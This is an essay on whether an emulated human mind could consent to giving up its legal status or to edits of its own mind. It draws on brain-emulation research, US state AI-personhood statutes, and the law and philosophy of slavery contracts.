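# Consent to Self-Modification and the Inalienable Status of Emulated Persons

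## What is an emulated person's status, and how could editing a mind end it?

An emulated person is a human mind reproduced in software from a scan of a particular person's brain, closely enough to think and act as that person did. Nobody has made one yet, but philosophers have discussed the possibility for decades, partly because a mind running as software could be changed in ways that teaching, surgery and drugs cannot change a living brain. An emulated person could agree to have parts of her mind rewritten, or could have a copy made and let someone rewrite the copy.

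If the law gave emulated persons rights that it denied to designed minds, meaning artificial minds that engineers build or train from scratch, an emulated person might lose those rights through some edits to their mind. Whether the person's own consent should make such a loss valid is a new question, but it resembles older ones in the philosophy of inalienable rights, the law on slavery contracts, which courts refuse to enforce, the rules on renouncing citizenship, and the ethics of consent to changes that remake the person who consents. Those doctrines were developed with biological humans in mind, so they apply to emulated persons only by analogy.

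### Whole brain emulation

Whole brain emulation is the attempt to build a computer model that reproduces a brain's inner workings as well as its outward behaviour. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) adopts Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 distinction between simulation and emulation. A simulation matches its target's outputs without necessarily reproducing their causes, while an emulation matches them because it runs the same internal causal processes, at a chosen level of physical detail.

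Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It may write like the diarist, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. A chatbot trained on a dead woman's letters is therefore not an emulated person, however well it imitates her voice. Zanichelli and colleagues treat faithfulness as a separate matter of degree, so this distinction does not settle how accurate an emulation must be, and a law on emulated persons would have to set a minimum.

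Emulating a brain takes three stages. Researchers first record the activity of neurons in the living brain. After death, they map its wiring by fixing the brain chemically, cutting it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick, imaging the sections (usually with an electron microscope) and tracing every cell through the stack. Finally, they fit a computer model to both sets of data and test it, either against recordings they held back or by connecting it to a simulated or robotic body and comparing its behaviour with the original's. Because mapping destroys the brain, a person emulated this way would begin to run only after the human original had died, so the first legal question about her would be what survives a death.

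By September 2025 the field was far from a human emulation. Models of the roundworm *C. elegans* based on its wiring diagram reproduced specific behaviours, and whole-brain models of the fruit fly reproduced the known dynamics of some circuits. Researchers had fully reconstructed the wiring of several adult fly brains. They had also imaged several whole larval zebrafish brains in enough detail to see single synapses, but were still correcting the tracing of the neurons. The cost of reconstructing a neuron had fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm map to roughly $100 in the zebrafish projects. Simulations on large computing clusters had approached the scale of a human brain, but only with simplified neurons. They show that the hardware can handle the computation, but little about whether it could run a person's mind.

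Recording the brain's activity lagged behind mapping its wiring. No method had captured single spikes from more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. Most models left out neuromodulators, the chemicals that adjust how whole circuits respond. Data on wiring and activity from the same individual remain exceptionally rare, and this gap may matter most for emulated persons, because each has to be a particular individual. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly towards brain emulation. Their survey does not cover consciousness or the preservation of personality.

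### Why anyone expects protected status

Protected status is a hypothetical legal standing that would give emulated persons rights that designed minds lack. No legislature is known to have granted it. For the sake of argument, it can include the right not to be deleted, owned by someone else, or copied or altered without consent, and the right to be paid for work.

The main reason to expect an emulated person to have some legal status is her continuity with the human whose brain was scanned. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) suggests that sufficiently faithful human emulations would be conscious, and that emulation can amount to survival for the person emulated, much as someone survives a coma and wakes. The human who was scanned had rights. If the emulation is that same human, a court that recognised her would be letting her keep those rights,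 as a coma patient does, which is a much smaller step than granting rights to a machine.

They offer these propositions tentatively. Anyone who agrees with John Searle that running a program is never enough for a mind will see the emulation as only a good likeness of someone who died. The coma comparison also weakens once there are copies, because a coma patient wakes up as one person. If Ines is emulated and then duplicated, both versions remember her childhood and have an equal claim to have lived through it. Continuity explains why one emulation should inherit her rights, but a further argument is needed to show that each new copy should too.

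A being's legal standing can also differ from its moral standing. Bostrom and Shulman hold that there could be overriding practical reasons for the law to treat two beings of equal moral status differently. In their example, a state might limit the political power of copies produced by illegal mass replication, to remove the incentive to make them.

### Would existing personhood laws cover an emulation?

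Some American states have already legislated on whether artificial intelligence can be a legal person, but their lawmakers were not thinking of emulated humans. Tammy Nichols, a member of Idaho's House, warned her colleagues in 2022 of orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots, according to Liebman's *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026). The sponsors of Tennessee's bill pointed to chatbots running for office and robots appointed to run companies (Tennessee House Republicans, *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths*, 2026). A Kentucky lawmaker wants to stop people from escaping criminal responsibility on the grounds that they used AI (Buczek, *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*, 2026). An emulated person would still have to deal with the wording these lawmakers chose, which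 differs from state to state.

Idaho has the shortest rule. Under the Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023), environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood". The section doesn't define artificial intelligence. The term would cover any mind on a computer if "artificial" describes the medium, but arguably not a copy of a human mind if it describes how the mind came about. In the second case, the state would have to argue that an emulated person is an "inanimate object", and she could reply that she is the running mind, not the computer. She could also argue that she isn't asking to be granted personhood, because she had it before her scan and never lost it. However, the section's saving clause for existing legal persons covers only municipalities, corporations and similar entities that Idaho recognised before July 2022.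 These arguments rest on the wording alone, since no court can yet have heard such a claimant.

The Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) closes the gap left by the verb in Idaho's law. A governmental entity may neither grant legal personhood to any of eleven listed things "nor recognize legal personhood in" them. This applies to courts, the legislature and rule-making agencies. It also rules out a corporate kind of standing, because legal personhood includes the standing of persons other than individuals. The chapter defines a human being as a member of the species *Homo sapiens*, but this definition matters chiefly for the last item on the list, members of a taxonomic domain other than human beings, which doesn't cover software. The items that could cover an emulated person are "artificial intelligence" and "an inanimate object", and the chapter defines neither.

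Liebman reports that Walt Brooks, who sponsored the Utah bill, described it as identifying personhood with a human being "and that's it". Lawyers for an emulated person could quote him as readily as lawyers for the state. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an American group that litigates for animals, argues in its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) that the law is vague and unconstitutional on its face. The case was still pending in June 2026.

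Tennessee's wording is the broadest. Since April 2026 the term "person" in the state's code has excluded artificial intelligence, algorithms, software programs, computer hardware and machines of any type, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy. An emulated person is a software program on almost any description, so the argument over the word "artificial" would not help her, but an amendment to the bill might. The bill as filed also defined "human being" and "natural person" as an individual living member of *Homo sapiens*. On 6 April the Senate cut it down to the one sentence about "person", according to LegiList's *SB 837*, though the law firm Orrick's tracker still summarises the wider version. Tennessee law gives some rights to "human beings" and "natural persons", and the enacted sentence does not change either term, so an emulated person could try to claim under those provisions,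 with uncertain prospects.

Other states have followed or tried to. In *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), Tony Rost, director of an organisation called The Harder Problem, counted at least nine states with such laws or bills. His count includes North Dakota, but Liebman shows that legislators there removed the prohibition before passage and enacted only a general definition of "person". The Missouri bill *HB 2286* repeats Utah's list almost item for item. Ohio's House Bill 469 would instead bar AI systems from being considered conscious or self-aware. If it became law and a court classed an emulation as an AI system, evidence about her mind would make no legal difference.

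Based on the wording, an emulated person would very probably not count as a "person" in Tennessee, would probably not count as one in Utah, and would have an arguable case in Idaho. A legislature that wanted to protect emulated persons would have to write an exception that defines who qualifies, and an edit to someone's mind might remove whatever feature the definition relies on.

### Three grounds for status

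Lawmakers are free to choose that feature. Under what Liebman calls the orthodox theory, a legal person is anything that bears legal rights or duties, which is why corporations and ships can be persons. The legal philosopher Visa Kurki's rival bundle theory treats personhood as a cluster of separate incidents, such as holding fundamental rights or being open to liability. If Kurki is right, an emulated person could lose her standing one incident at a time. Three grounds for protected status seem most likely. The sorting that follows is an inference, since no statute uses any of them for emulations.

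Human origin is the ground for status closest to the continuity argument. On this view, a mind has status because it came from a human brain, so signing a document cannot end that status. Whether an edit can end it depends on how the legislature defines origin. If origin means lineage, any mind descended from a scan keeps its status, even if nine-tenths of it is new code. Few legislatures would accept that, since a firm could then pass off a designed mind as human by building it around a small piece of scanned brain. If origin means make-up, some minimum share of the present mind must derive from the scan, and an edit that replaces enough of it ends the status. This is a disqualifying edit, meaning one that leaves a mind fully capable but outside the legal definition of an emulated person. A third definition would require the mind to keep resembling the original human. This would be harsh,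 because people naturally change over time, and an emulated person who ran for two centuries might lose her rights without editing anything.

A legislature might instead base status on mental capacities, such as consciousness or the ability to form and revise one's own plans. A disqualifying edit would then leave status intact, because the edited mind would keep those capacities. A capacity-removing edit, which destroys the abilities on which personhood is thought to rest, could still end it. Bostrom and Shulman cite two philosophers who resist this conclusion for humans. Mary Ann Warren holds that relationships with beings of higher status can raise a being's own status, and Shelly Kagan gives severely disabled humans a higher status than animals with similar faculties because they came close to having typical human ones. Either argument might extend to an emulated person who had lost the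 ability to plan.

Capacities alone also cannot explain the supposed special status of emulated persons, because a designed mind with the same capacities would qualify too. A status that only emulated persons have must therefore rest at least partly on their origin or on some official act. Bostrom and Shulman propose, as a principle for consideration, that origin should make no difference to moral status.

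The official act would be registration. An authority would enter the mind on a register, and the entry would confer the rights, much as incorporation creates a company. Copying gives a state a reason to want a register. Bostrom and Shulman warn that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a state must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the making of such minds. If status depended only on registration, the obvious threat would be renunciation, in which a mind gives up its status by formal declaration without being changed. Editing a mind would end its status only if the rules required an altered mind to register again. A copy that nobody registered would never acquire the status.

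### Giving up a right

An inalienable right is one that its holder cannot give up, even by free and informed consent. An unforfeitable right is one that its holder cannot lose through wrongdoing. The right to liberty is inalienable but forfeitable, since nobody can sell themselves into bondage but courts can imprison people for crimes. Protected status could work the same way, or a person could be free to give it up while no court could withdraw it as a punishment. The mass-produced copies in Bostrom and Shulman's example neither gave up nor forfeited their standing, because they didn't agree to its reduction or do anything to deserve it.

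An inalienable right can also be waived, even repeatedly, without being relinquished. Waiving a right sets it aside on one occasion, whereas relinquishing it gives it up permanently. A boxer who steps into the ring waives his claim against being punched by that opponent, during that bout and within the rules, but otherwise keeps the claim.

In the 1910s, the American jurist Wesley Newcomb Hohfeld distinguished several things that lawyers call a "right". A claim is a right that corresponds to someone else's duty. If I have a claim that you not enter my house, you have a duty to stay out. A power is the ability to change claims and duties through a legally recognised act, such as signing a lease or making a will. Hohfeld called the lack of a given power a disability, a technical term unrelated to illness.

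An inalienable right, in these terms, is a claim that its holder has no power to extinguish. Whatever she signs, the other party's duties to her stay the same. This differs from a prohibition. A person who tries to sell her liberty need not commit an offence or face punishment, because her signature has no legal effect.

### Ines and the three offers

Ines, a hypothetical emulated accountant, has protected status. A firm wants her skills without the duties her status imposes on it, so it makes her three offers. She fully understands the offers, and nobody threatens her.

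Under offer A, she signs a renunciation and her mind stays exactly as it is. Under offer B, she accepts a disqualifying edit, in which engineers replace parts of her mind with designed modules that are quicker at tax law and arithmetic. The resulting mind is at least as able as before but no longer meets the legal definition of an emulated person. Under offer C, she accepts a capacity-removing edit, after which she can still reconcile accounts but can no longer form or revise her own plans.

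In Hohfeld's terms, the offers need separate treatment. Under Offer A, Ines would use a power to extinguish her claims, so a rule that she has no such power blocks it. Under Offer B, she would only waive her claim against alteration on a single occasion, as any emulated person would for a routine repair, but her status would then end because she would no longer meet the definition. Similarly, a voter cannot sell her vote, but she loses her right to vote in a town by moving away. Offer C has the same form as B, except that the mind left at the end may be unable to object to anything. A legislature could therefore declare protected status inalienable, in the sense defined above, without blocking Offer B or C.

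Each offer can also take two forms. It may apply to Ines's only running instance, the mind now living her life. Or the firm may make a separate copy of her and apply the declaration or the edit to that copy before it first runs, while Ines carries on as she was. Her successor is any mind that results, whether it is the same running mind after an edit, a separate copy or a new mind built from her. In either form, Ines might keep a saved earlier version, a stored copy of her mind from before the change that someone could run again.

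| Case | What Ines agrees to | Whose status is at stake | The mind afterwards | Ground that the change threatens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Renunciation | Her own | Unchanged | Registration |
| A2 | Renunciation on behalf of a copy | The copy's; Ines keeps hers | Identical to Ines at the moment of copying | Registration |
| B1 | Disqualifying edit | Her own | Fully capable, partly designed | Human origin, if the law measures make-up |
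| B2 | Disqualifying edit to a copy | The copy's; Ines keeps hers | Fully capable, partly designed, with Ines's memories | Human origin, if the law measures make-up |
| C1 | Capacity-removing edit | Her own | Skilled, but unable to form or revise plans | Mental capacities |
| C2 | Capacity-removing edit to a copy | The copy's; Ines keeps hers | Skilled, but unable to form or revise plans; Ines herself is unaffected | Mental capacities |

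## Why do courts refuse to enforce a contract of slavery?

Offer A, in which Ines signs away her status but keeps her mind as it is, has the closest precedent of the firm's three offers. Free people have made themselves slaves by agreement, and for long periods the law allowed it. Courts today would treat such an agreement as void. Judges and philosophers have given several reasons, which do not all rule out the same agreements. Some rule out any attempt to hand a person over, some rule it out because of the harm it does, and some rule it out only when it is permanent.

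### When the law allowed it

Justinian's *Institutes*, the sixth-century textbook of Roman law, list three ways of becoming a slave: birth to a slave mother, capture in war, and a sale in which a free person over twenty lets someone sell him so that he can share the price. Roman jurists called such sales fraud. The historian Alice Rio (2012), in *Self-sale and Voluntary Entry into Unfreedom, 300–1100*, explains that the man could reclaim his freedom only if he had not known he was free, had been under twenty, or had dealt with a buyer who also knew he was free. In practice, courts treated taking a share of the price as proof that he had known, because slaves got no share of their own price. His punishment was to remain the buyer's slave.

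Emperors annulled some self-sales on appeal, but Rio doubts they did it to protect liberty, because the same rulings often struck down informal grants of freedom. In the third century, a man complained to Valerian and Gallienus that someone had forced him to sign a paper calling himself a slave. They replied that the paper would have been void even without the force, because a private agreement could not make him a slave. Rio suspects tax explains much of these rulings, since a self-seller's tax liability passed to his master and the state needed to know who was free. The only emperor she finds who seriously tried to stop self-sale is Leo VI, who ruled Byzantium in the late ninth century. He ordered both buyer and seller flogged and left the seller free.

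What people gave up also varied. The eleventh-century Book of Serfs of the abbey of Marmoutier contains sixty-five cases of people giving themselves to the monastery. Dominique Barthélemy, whose work Rio discusses, found that some who made such agreements were skilled workers or administrators entering a kind of career, and that they bargained hard over the terms.

The American statutes came much later and applied only to free Black people. Under the Virginia General Assembly's *An ACT providing for the voluntary enslavement of the free negroes*, passed in February 1856, a woman of eighteen or a man of twenty-one could ask a court to make them the slave of a master they named. The petitioner signed before two witnesses, and the clerk posted a notice on the courthouse door for a month. The court then examined the petitioner and the proposed master separately, while the state's attorney watched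 for injustice. If the judge found no fraud or collusion, he estimated what the petitioner would be worth as a slave, and the master paid half that sum, which went to the public treasury rather than to the petitioner. The petitioner then had the same legal status as someone born a slave, although any children a woman had already borne stayed free.

Emily West's *Nominal slavery, free people of colour, and enslavement requests* (2020) counts seven states that passed laws between 1856 and the Civil War allowing free Black people to enslave themselves. David Ellerman's *Inalienable Rights* (2010) counts six, following an older history by Lewis Gray. Few people used the laws. West found 143 petitions across the South, where about a quarter of a million free Black people lived in 1860. Ted Maris-Wolf's *Liberty, Bondage, and the Pursuit of Happiness* (2011) counts more than 110 people who proposed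 to enslave themselves in Virginia between 1854 and 1864.

Both historians trace most of these requests to family ties. According to the Library of Virginia, an 1806 law required newly freed people to leave the state within a year, and the government could sell those who stayed. Virginia enforced the law only occasionally, but a freed man whose wife was still a slave could never be sure of staying with her. Walker Fitch, a labourer of about twenty-one, told the Virginia legislature in 1861 that he was "weary of freedom" and wished to belong to Michael Harman, who already owned his wife and children. Harman wrote out the petition himself, and West suspects that he wanted a strong young worker for free. She also thinks Fitch may have had good reason to agree, because he already worked for Harman and could live with his wife and children if he became Harman's slave. No record of the outcome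 survives.

Arkansas left even less choice. An 1859 law barred free Black people from living in the state after 1 January 1860 unless they chose an owner. A county sheriff seized Robert Deam, aged fifty-five, for staying, and Deam "selected" Thomas Yell, in whose household he had been living ten years earlier. The court valued Deam at $250, and Yell paid half.

West and Maris-Wolf disagree about what the lawmakers wanted. West sees the statutes as part of a longer movement towards enslaving all free Black Southerners. Maris-Wolf argues that in Virginia the safeguards were real and the state, if anything, tried to prevent self-enslavement. Even if he is right, the safeguards were aimed at the wrong kind of pressure. A judge who questioned Fitch alone could have discovered whether Harman had bullied him, but the pressure on Fitch came largely from the state's own laws, and examining the two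 parties would not have removed it.

### Why consent was no defence

The Thirteenth Amendment, ratified in 1865, forbids slavery and "involuntary servitude" in the United States, except as punishment for crime. Employers argued that workers who had agreed to serve were serving voluntarily, so the amendment did not protect them. They used this argument mostly in disputes over peonage, a system in which debtors had to work for their creditors until they had repaid them. The Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Bailey v. Alabama* traces peonage to Spanish Mexico. Congress outlawed peonage in 1867, and its ban covered "voluntary or involuntary" service.

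Peons did not always want release. In the *Peonage Cases* (1903), a federal court in Alabama recounted that judges in New Mexico had freed every peon who applied, but many went back to masters who would feed and clothe their families.

At first the Supreme Court took the argument from consent seriously. *Robertson v. Baldwin* (1897) concerned merchant sailors arrested for deserting their ship. According to Justia's summary, the Court held that the Amendment was never meant to cover seamen's contracts, which had always involved some surrender of personal liberty. In a passage reprinted in Chest of Books' *Seamen*, the majority also favored the view that a servitude entered willingly does not become involuntary when the servant later wants to leave. A court might decline to enforce a man's agreement to serve for life, but in the majority's view his servitude would not be involuntary.

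Eight years later the U.S. Supreme Court took a different view of debtors in *Clyatt v. United States* (1905). Samuel Clyatt had gone from Georgia to Florida, where he had Will Gordon and Mose Ridley arrested on larceny warrants, and then took them back to work off a debt. Justice David Brewer wrote that calling peonage voluntary or involuntary describes only how it began. The Thirteenth Amendment condemns the compulsory service whether the debtor agreed to it by contract or the law forced him into it. A debtor may still agree to pay by working. If he breaks the agreement, he owes damages like anyone else who breaks a contract, but nobody may force him to keep working. Clyatt still won his appeal, because the indictment accused him of *returning* the two men to peonage and the prosecution had not shown that they had ever been in it.

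This reasoning predates the Thirteenth Amendment. Mary Clark, a Black woman in Indiana, bound herself to serve as a housemaid for twenty years, then asked a court to release her. In 1821 the state's supreme court held that her wish to leave made the service involuntary, and it freed her under Indiana's constitution.

Alabama tried to reach the same result as peonage through its criminal law. A worker who took an advance on his wages, left without just cause and did not repay it was presumed guilty of fraud, and the state's rules of evidence barred him from testifying about his unspoken intentions. The defendant in *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911), Alonzo Bailey, had contracted to work for a year as a farm hand, taken a $15 advance and left after about five weeks. The trial court fined him $30 plus costs, or 136 days of hard labour if he could not pay. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction,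 holding that a state may not compel labour by making it a crime to stop, and that Bailey's agreement to do the work made no difference. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes dissented. According to Justia's annotations, he argued that a state may punish breach of contract as a crime, and that hard labour in a jail, for no private master, is not peonage. The majority looked instead at the statute's natural effect, which was to keep indebted labourers on the farm.

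Under these cases, a worker can take on a duty to work, and a duty to pay if she fails to, but she has no power, in Hohfeld's sense, to give her employer a right to compel her labour. The 1867 Act also made anyone who held a peon liable to between one and five years in prison, while the peon committed no offence. Roman law instead punished the man who sold himself and protected the buyer.

### The case for enforcing it

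The judges were interpreting a constitution, which settles what American courts will do but not whether a free society should deny its members this power. Robert Nozick, the American libertarian philosopher, wrote in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that a free system would allow a person to sell himself into slavery. He hardly argues for this, but it follows easily from his other views. If people own themselves and their labour, and may sell what they own to any willing buyer, a rule against this one sale needs a special justification. Judith Jarvis Thomson also accepted voluntary slavery, and Hillel Steiner argued that people can waive the right of self-ownership like any other right.

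Ellerman thinks Nozick helped philosophy by following his premises to their conclusion. In 1982 Ellerman published a satire of Nozick under the name J. Philmore, "The Libertarian Case for Slavery", which defended slavery contracts with libertarian arguments presented as serious. He wanted to show how weak the usual liberal replies were and prompt better ones. He points out that defenders of real slavery often appealed to consent. The German jurist Samuel Pufendorf held that a child born to a slave owed a lifetime's service in return for food and upbringing. Samuel Seabury, an American clergyman writing in 1861, compared the slave's tacit agreement to the social contract, which is also unsigned. Someone who objects to slavery only because it is forced has no grounds to object when the consent is genuine.

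### Objections to the transfer itself

John Locke argued in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that no agreement can make a person a slave. He used "slave" to mean someone whose master may kill him at will. He reasoned that nobody can give another person more power than he has himself, and that nobody has arbitrary power over his own life, because human beings are God's workmanship and may not destroy themselves.

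This argument persuades only those who accept what Locke says about suicide. If people may end their own lives, he has given no reason why they may not license someone else to do it. The argument also rules out very little. Ellerman points out that Locke had no objection to a person's selling himself into service under a master with limited powers, which he called "Drudgery". William Blackstone, whose eighteenth-century commentaries shaped English and American law, similarly held that a slave became free on landing in England, but that his master kept any right he had lawfully acquired to the slave's perpetual service. Locke also thought that a captive in a just war had forfeited his life, so his captor could keep him as a slave. Ellerman notes that Locke seems to have justified slavery in the Carolinas this way, by treating the raids into Africa as just wars.

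Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in *The Social Contract* (1762), objected to the bargain rather than the seller's title. Someone who gives up all liberty also gives up moral agency, since an act has no moral character if the person has no will of their own in it. The seller also gets nothing in exchange, because anything the master pays the slave still belongs to the master. Rousseau added that even a man who could sell himself could not sell his children. Immanuel Kant, in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), argued that a contract of slavery contradicts itself. Only persons can make contracts and be bound by them, and this contract would make one party cease to be a person. That party would have no duty to keep it, and the master could rely only on force. Kant accepted that people may hire themselves out, provided that the kind and amount of work are definite.

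The philosopher Danny Frederick replies in *Voluntary Slavery* (2014) that this kind of argument takes a metaphor literally. A slave resembles a thing in some ways but is still a person with duties, and slaveholding societies punished slaves for their crimes. If a slave had to be a mere thing, there could never have been any slaves. He can also answer Rousseau's complaint about the price, since the buyer could pay before the service begins and the seller could spend the money or give it to his family while he is still free.

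It also does not seem contradictory for a contract to end the existence of one of its parties. A company that merges into another ceases to exist, but this does not void the merger agreement, because the company has already done everything it promised. A carefully drafted self-sale could work the same way. Kant could reply that a dissolved company has no will left to overrule, whereas the slave still has one, and someone has to force her to work. That seems right, but it is a moral objection to coercing a person who still exists, and it does not depend on a contradiction in the contract.

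Ellerman's own argument is that people cannot sell their agency the way they sell a shovel, which the buyer can then use and the seller no longer has. Francis Hutcheson, the Scottish philosopher from whom Thomas Jefferson took the distinction between alienable and unalienable rights, held that a right is inalienable if no such transfer can take effect. His example was private judgement, since nobody can change her real opinions because someone else tells her to. Martin Luther had made the same point about faith, writing that another person can no more believe for me than go to hell for me. Ellerman extends it to decision and responsibility in general. A slave who obeys an order has decided to obey it and remains responsible for what she does. A court that enforced her contract would have to count her obedience as a transfer of agency that never took place, and give her the legal role of a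 thing while she remained a responsible adult. Ellerman calls this a fraud on an institutional scale.

Ellerman has good evidence from criminal law. If a master and his servant commit a robbery together, the court convicts both, and the servant cannot plead that his decisions belonged to his master. Ellerman asks why the law should stop recognizing the servant's responsibility when the work is lawful.

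The argument also condemns ordinary employment, because an employee can no more hand over her actions for eight hours than for life. Ellerman accepts this and regards employment as the renting of human beings. Most people will think instead that the argument must be wrong somewhere, and Frederick's account of slavery suggests where. Under his definition, the owner acquires a legal right to direct another person's life. The slave keeps her ability to decide, and the contract does not require her to transfer it. Ellerman would answer that he objects to the law giving her a role so far out of line with the facts. But the law tolerates many fictions, so he needs a further premise to explain why this one is intolerable. The most plausible candidate is that the law ought not to deny a responsible person the standing that goes with responsibility. This strong premise condemns the slave's position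 whether or not she agreed to it, much as the Supreme Court did in *Clyatt*.

### Objections from harm

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas (1905), applying *Clyatt*, gave a more practical reason. It compared peonage contracts with usurious loans. State law made such loans void, even when the borrower had freely agreed, because poverty or ignorance generally drives borrowers to accept whatever terms the lender sets. The court thought poor labourers needed the same protection.

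This justifies a general rule, because courts cannot easily tell a desperate seller from a contented one. It hardly applies to someone like Ines, who has a profession and understands the terms. Walter Block and Stephen Kershnar, whom Frederick cites, argue that the rule can even hurt the people it protects. A parent might sell himself to buy food or medicine for his family, and a prisoner might prefer slavery to execution. If courts will not enforce the sale, nobody will pay for it, and the seller loses his best option. Fitch's petition gives this argument some support, since a refusal might have kept him apart from his wife and children. But a government that forbids such bargains can often relieve the desperation behind them. Virginia could have let Fitch live with his family as a free man by changing the laws that made his freedom so precarious and his family someone's property.

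Slave contracts may also harm other people. Joel Feinberg, in *Harm to Self* (1986), considered the public cost of supervising and enforcing them, the distress of people who know that there are slaves among them, and the danger that everyone would become used to suffering. Another worry is that workers who refused to sell themselves would have to compete with those who had. Frederick replies that the parties could pay the costs of enforcement, and that society tolerates many things that distress some people or dull their sympathies, such as nationalist politics. His reply is reasonable about distress but weaker about enforcement, because even if the parties paid, officials would still have to catch people who had changed their minds and return them to their owners. In Clyatt's case, a Georgia magistrate had issued the warrants for such an arrest.

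### Objections to permanence

John Stuart Mill discussed slavery contracts in *On Liberty* (1859), three years after Virginia passed its statute. He held that society should leave people alone in matters that concern only themselves, partly because a person's voluntary choice is evidence that what he chooses is at least endurable to him. A man who sells himself gives up all later use of his liberty in one act. His staying is then no longer evidence that the life suits him, because he cannot leave. He has also defeated the purpose of letting him choose. Mill concluded that the principle of freedom cannot require society to let a person give up his freedom entirely.

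Many readers take this as an exception to Mill's usual opposition to paternalism, and Rio calls it one of his few concessions. David Archard defends Mill against the charge of inconsistency in the 1990 article "Freedom Not to Be Free". On Archard's reading, Mill's argument concerns the scope of his principle, not the seller's welfare. Society respects choices because it values freedom, and that reason does not support a choice that abolishes the chooser's freedom. The seller may have some other ground for demanding that courts enforce his contract, but he cannot appeal to liberty.

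Critics of Mill's argument appeal to personal sovereignty. Feinberg compared a person's authority over her own life to a state's authority over its territory, and a state can give up its sovereignty by joining another. On this view, what matters is that the decision is hers, however little freedom it leaves her. Mill's argument also seems to exclude too much. A principle that protects only choices that preserve freedom would not protect suicide, which ends all future choice. Mill admitted that his reasons applied far beyond slavery, but said the necessities of life limit them, since people constantly have to accept some restriction of their freedom. This gives him no clear way to tell an acceptable long commitment from an unacceptable one.

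Frederick argues that courts should enforce voluntary slavery, but only for a fixed term. He thinks that people can discover what kind of life will fulfil them only by trying things out, and that some might be fulfilled by servitude. He imagines a dutiful servant like the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's *The Remains of the Day*, an anxious person who finds making decisions unbearable, and a weak-willed one who wants a master to hold her to her duties. Since such people could find out only by experiment, he concludes that voluntary slavery is permissible. However, anyone can be wrong about herself, or change, and a lifelong contract would leave her no way to correct the mistake. He would therefore limit the term to about five years, renewable when it ends, and the criminal law would forbid the owner to kill the slave. During the term the owner could use force to keep her, because Frederick thinks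 that a slave who could leave whenever she liked would only be play-acting.

Frederick's own reasoning makes the fixed term hard to defend. Someone who discovers her mistake in the second week has learned what the experiment could teach her but must still serve almost five years. Frederick acknowledges this further servitude and calls it relatively short and unavoidable. It is unavoidable only if the experiment is worth having, and he says he does not know whether any natural slaves exist.

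American courts would refuse to enforce Frederick's contract because the test in *Clyatt* is whether someone can compel the worker to stay, and a five-year term enforced by recapture fails that test just as a life term would. A promise to work for one employer until death would not be peonage if the worker could break it by paying damages. Military enlistment is the closest parallel in existing law to Frederick's proposal. Volunteers enlist for a fixed period, and the state can arrest them if they leave, which courts have accepted as a matter of national policy. Merchant sailors were in a similar position, although their masters were private, until Congress abolished imprisonment for desertion in 1915.

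## Do the arguments against self-sale apply to someone who edits their own mind?

A slavery contract left the seller's mind as it was. If Virginia had granted Walker Fitch's petition, he would have woken the next morning with the same wishes and the same ability to regret what he had done. Offer A would also leave Ines's mind unchanged. Offers B and C would change it, and several objections to self-sale depend on the seller's mind surviving the sale. In this simplified comparison, Ines makes no copies and her choice affects nobody else. None of the writers below discusses a case like hers, so each application to her is an inference.

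### Offer A: the same mind with fewer rights

Offer A differs from a slavery contract in that Ines gives up her claims against everybody at once instead of handing herself to a named master. Anyone who controlled the computer she runs on could then pause her, delete her or set her to work without wronging her in law. Feinberg's lecture *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life* (1977) describes a close parallel, an imagined legal system that lets a person sell someone else an irrevocable right to kill her, with the payment going in advance to a third party. The seller could still own property and go where she liked, and if the buyer was kind she might live to old age. But she would have no more claim to be spared by him than an insect has. After renouncing her claims, Ines would be in that position towards everyone.

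Feinberg distinguished degrees of giving up a right. A person who signs a living will waives her right to life in a weak sense, because she can change her mind at any point. He illustrated a stronger waiver with an invented spring festival at which armed men hunt one another in a forest for an hour. Each man who joins releases the others from their duty not to kill him, and he can't take this back until the hour is up. A sale of the right to life has no end date, and Feinberg called that renunciation. Offer A is also a renunciation, unless the law lets Ines recover her status. If she could do so by registering again, Offer A would be a revocable waiver, and the firm would get much less for its money.

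Ellerman's objection applies to Offer A almost unchanged. He also discusses coverture, the old English law of marriage, which is a closer parallel to the offer than slavery is. When a woman married, her legal existence merged into her husband's, and she could own property and make contracts only in his name. Ellerman imagines a modern version open to either sex, in which one adult agrees, for payment, to become the legal dependant of another. He thinks courts should hold this agreement void, because the dependant would remain a capable adult whom the law had agreed to treat as a child. Similarly, Ines could use her skill as an experienced accountant to negotiate the terms of her renunciation in the morning, and by the afternoon the law would treat her as equipment. Readers who reject Ellerman's attack on ordinary employment can still object that the law should not deny a responsible person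 the standing that goes with responsibility.

The test in *Clyatt* would also cover Offer A as soon as the firm used its new position to make her work. She would keep her own will, and if she later wanted to leave, someone would have to stop her. Mill's complaint about permanence applies for the same reason.

The strongest defence of Offer A is the view Feinberg called extreme antipaternalism, on which a free person may give up any right if her choice is informed, considered and uncoerced. Feinberg warned against dismissing this view too quickly, but added that the state might never have enough evidence that such a choice was voluntary to outweigh the presumption that no fully informed person in her right mind would make it. A court would have to find out whether anyone had threatened Ines, even though a thought experiment can stipulate that nobody did.

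### Offer C: when the legal fiction becomes a fact

Ellerman's argument depends on the factual claim that a slave remains a capable adult whatever she has signed. Severe brain damage can already make a capable adult incapable, but no employer would pay for that. The firm would have reason to pay for an edit that removed Ines's ability to form and revise plans but left her accounting skills intact.

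Offer C would therefore make the lesser legal role fit the facts. In Ellerman's example, the servant is convicted along with his master. But if the firm used the edited mind to falsify its accounts, a court could hardly convict the mind alongside the directors, since a mind that can't form its own plans probably can't form a guilty intention either. The court would treat it as a tool, much as it treats the firm's spreadsheet.

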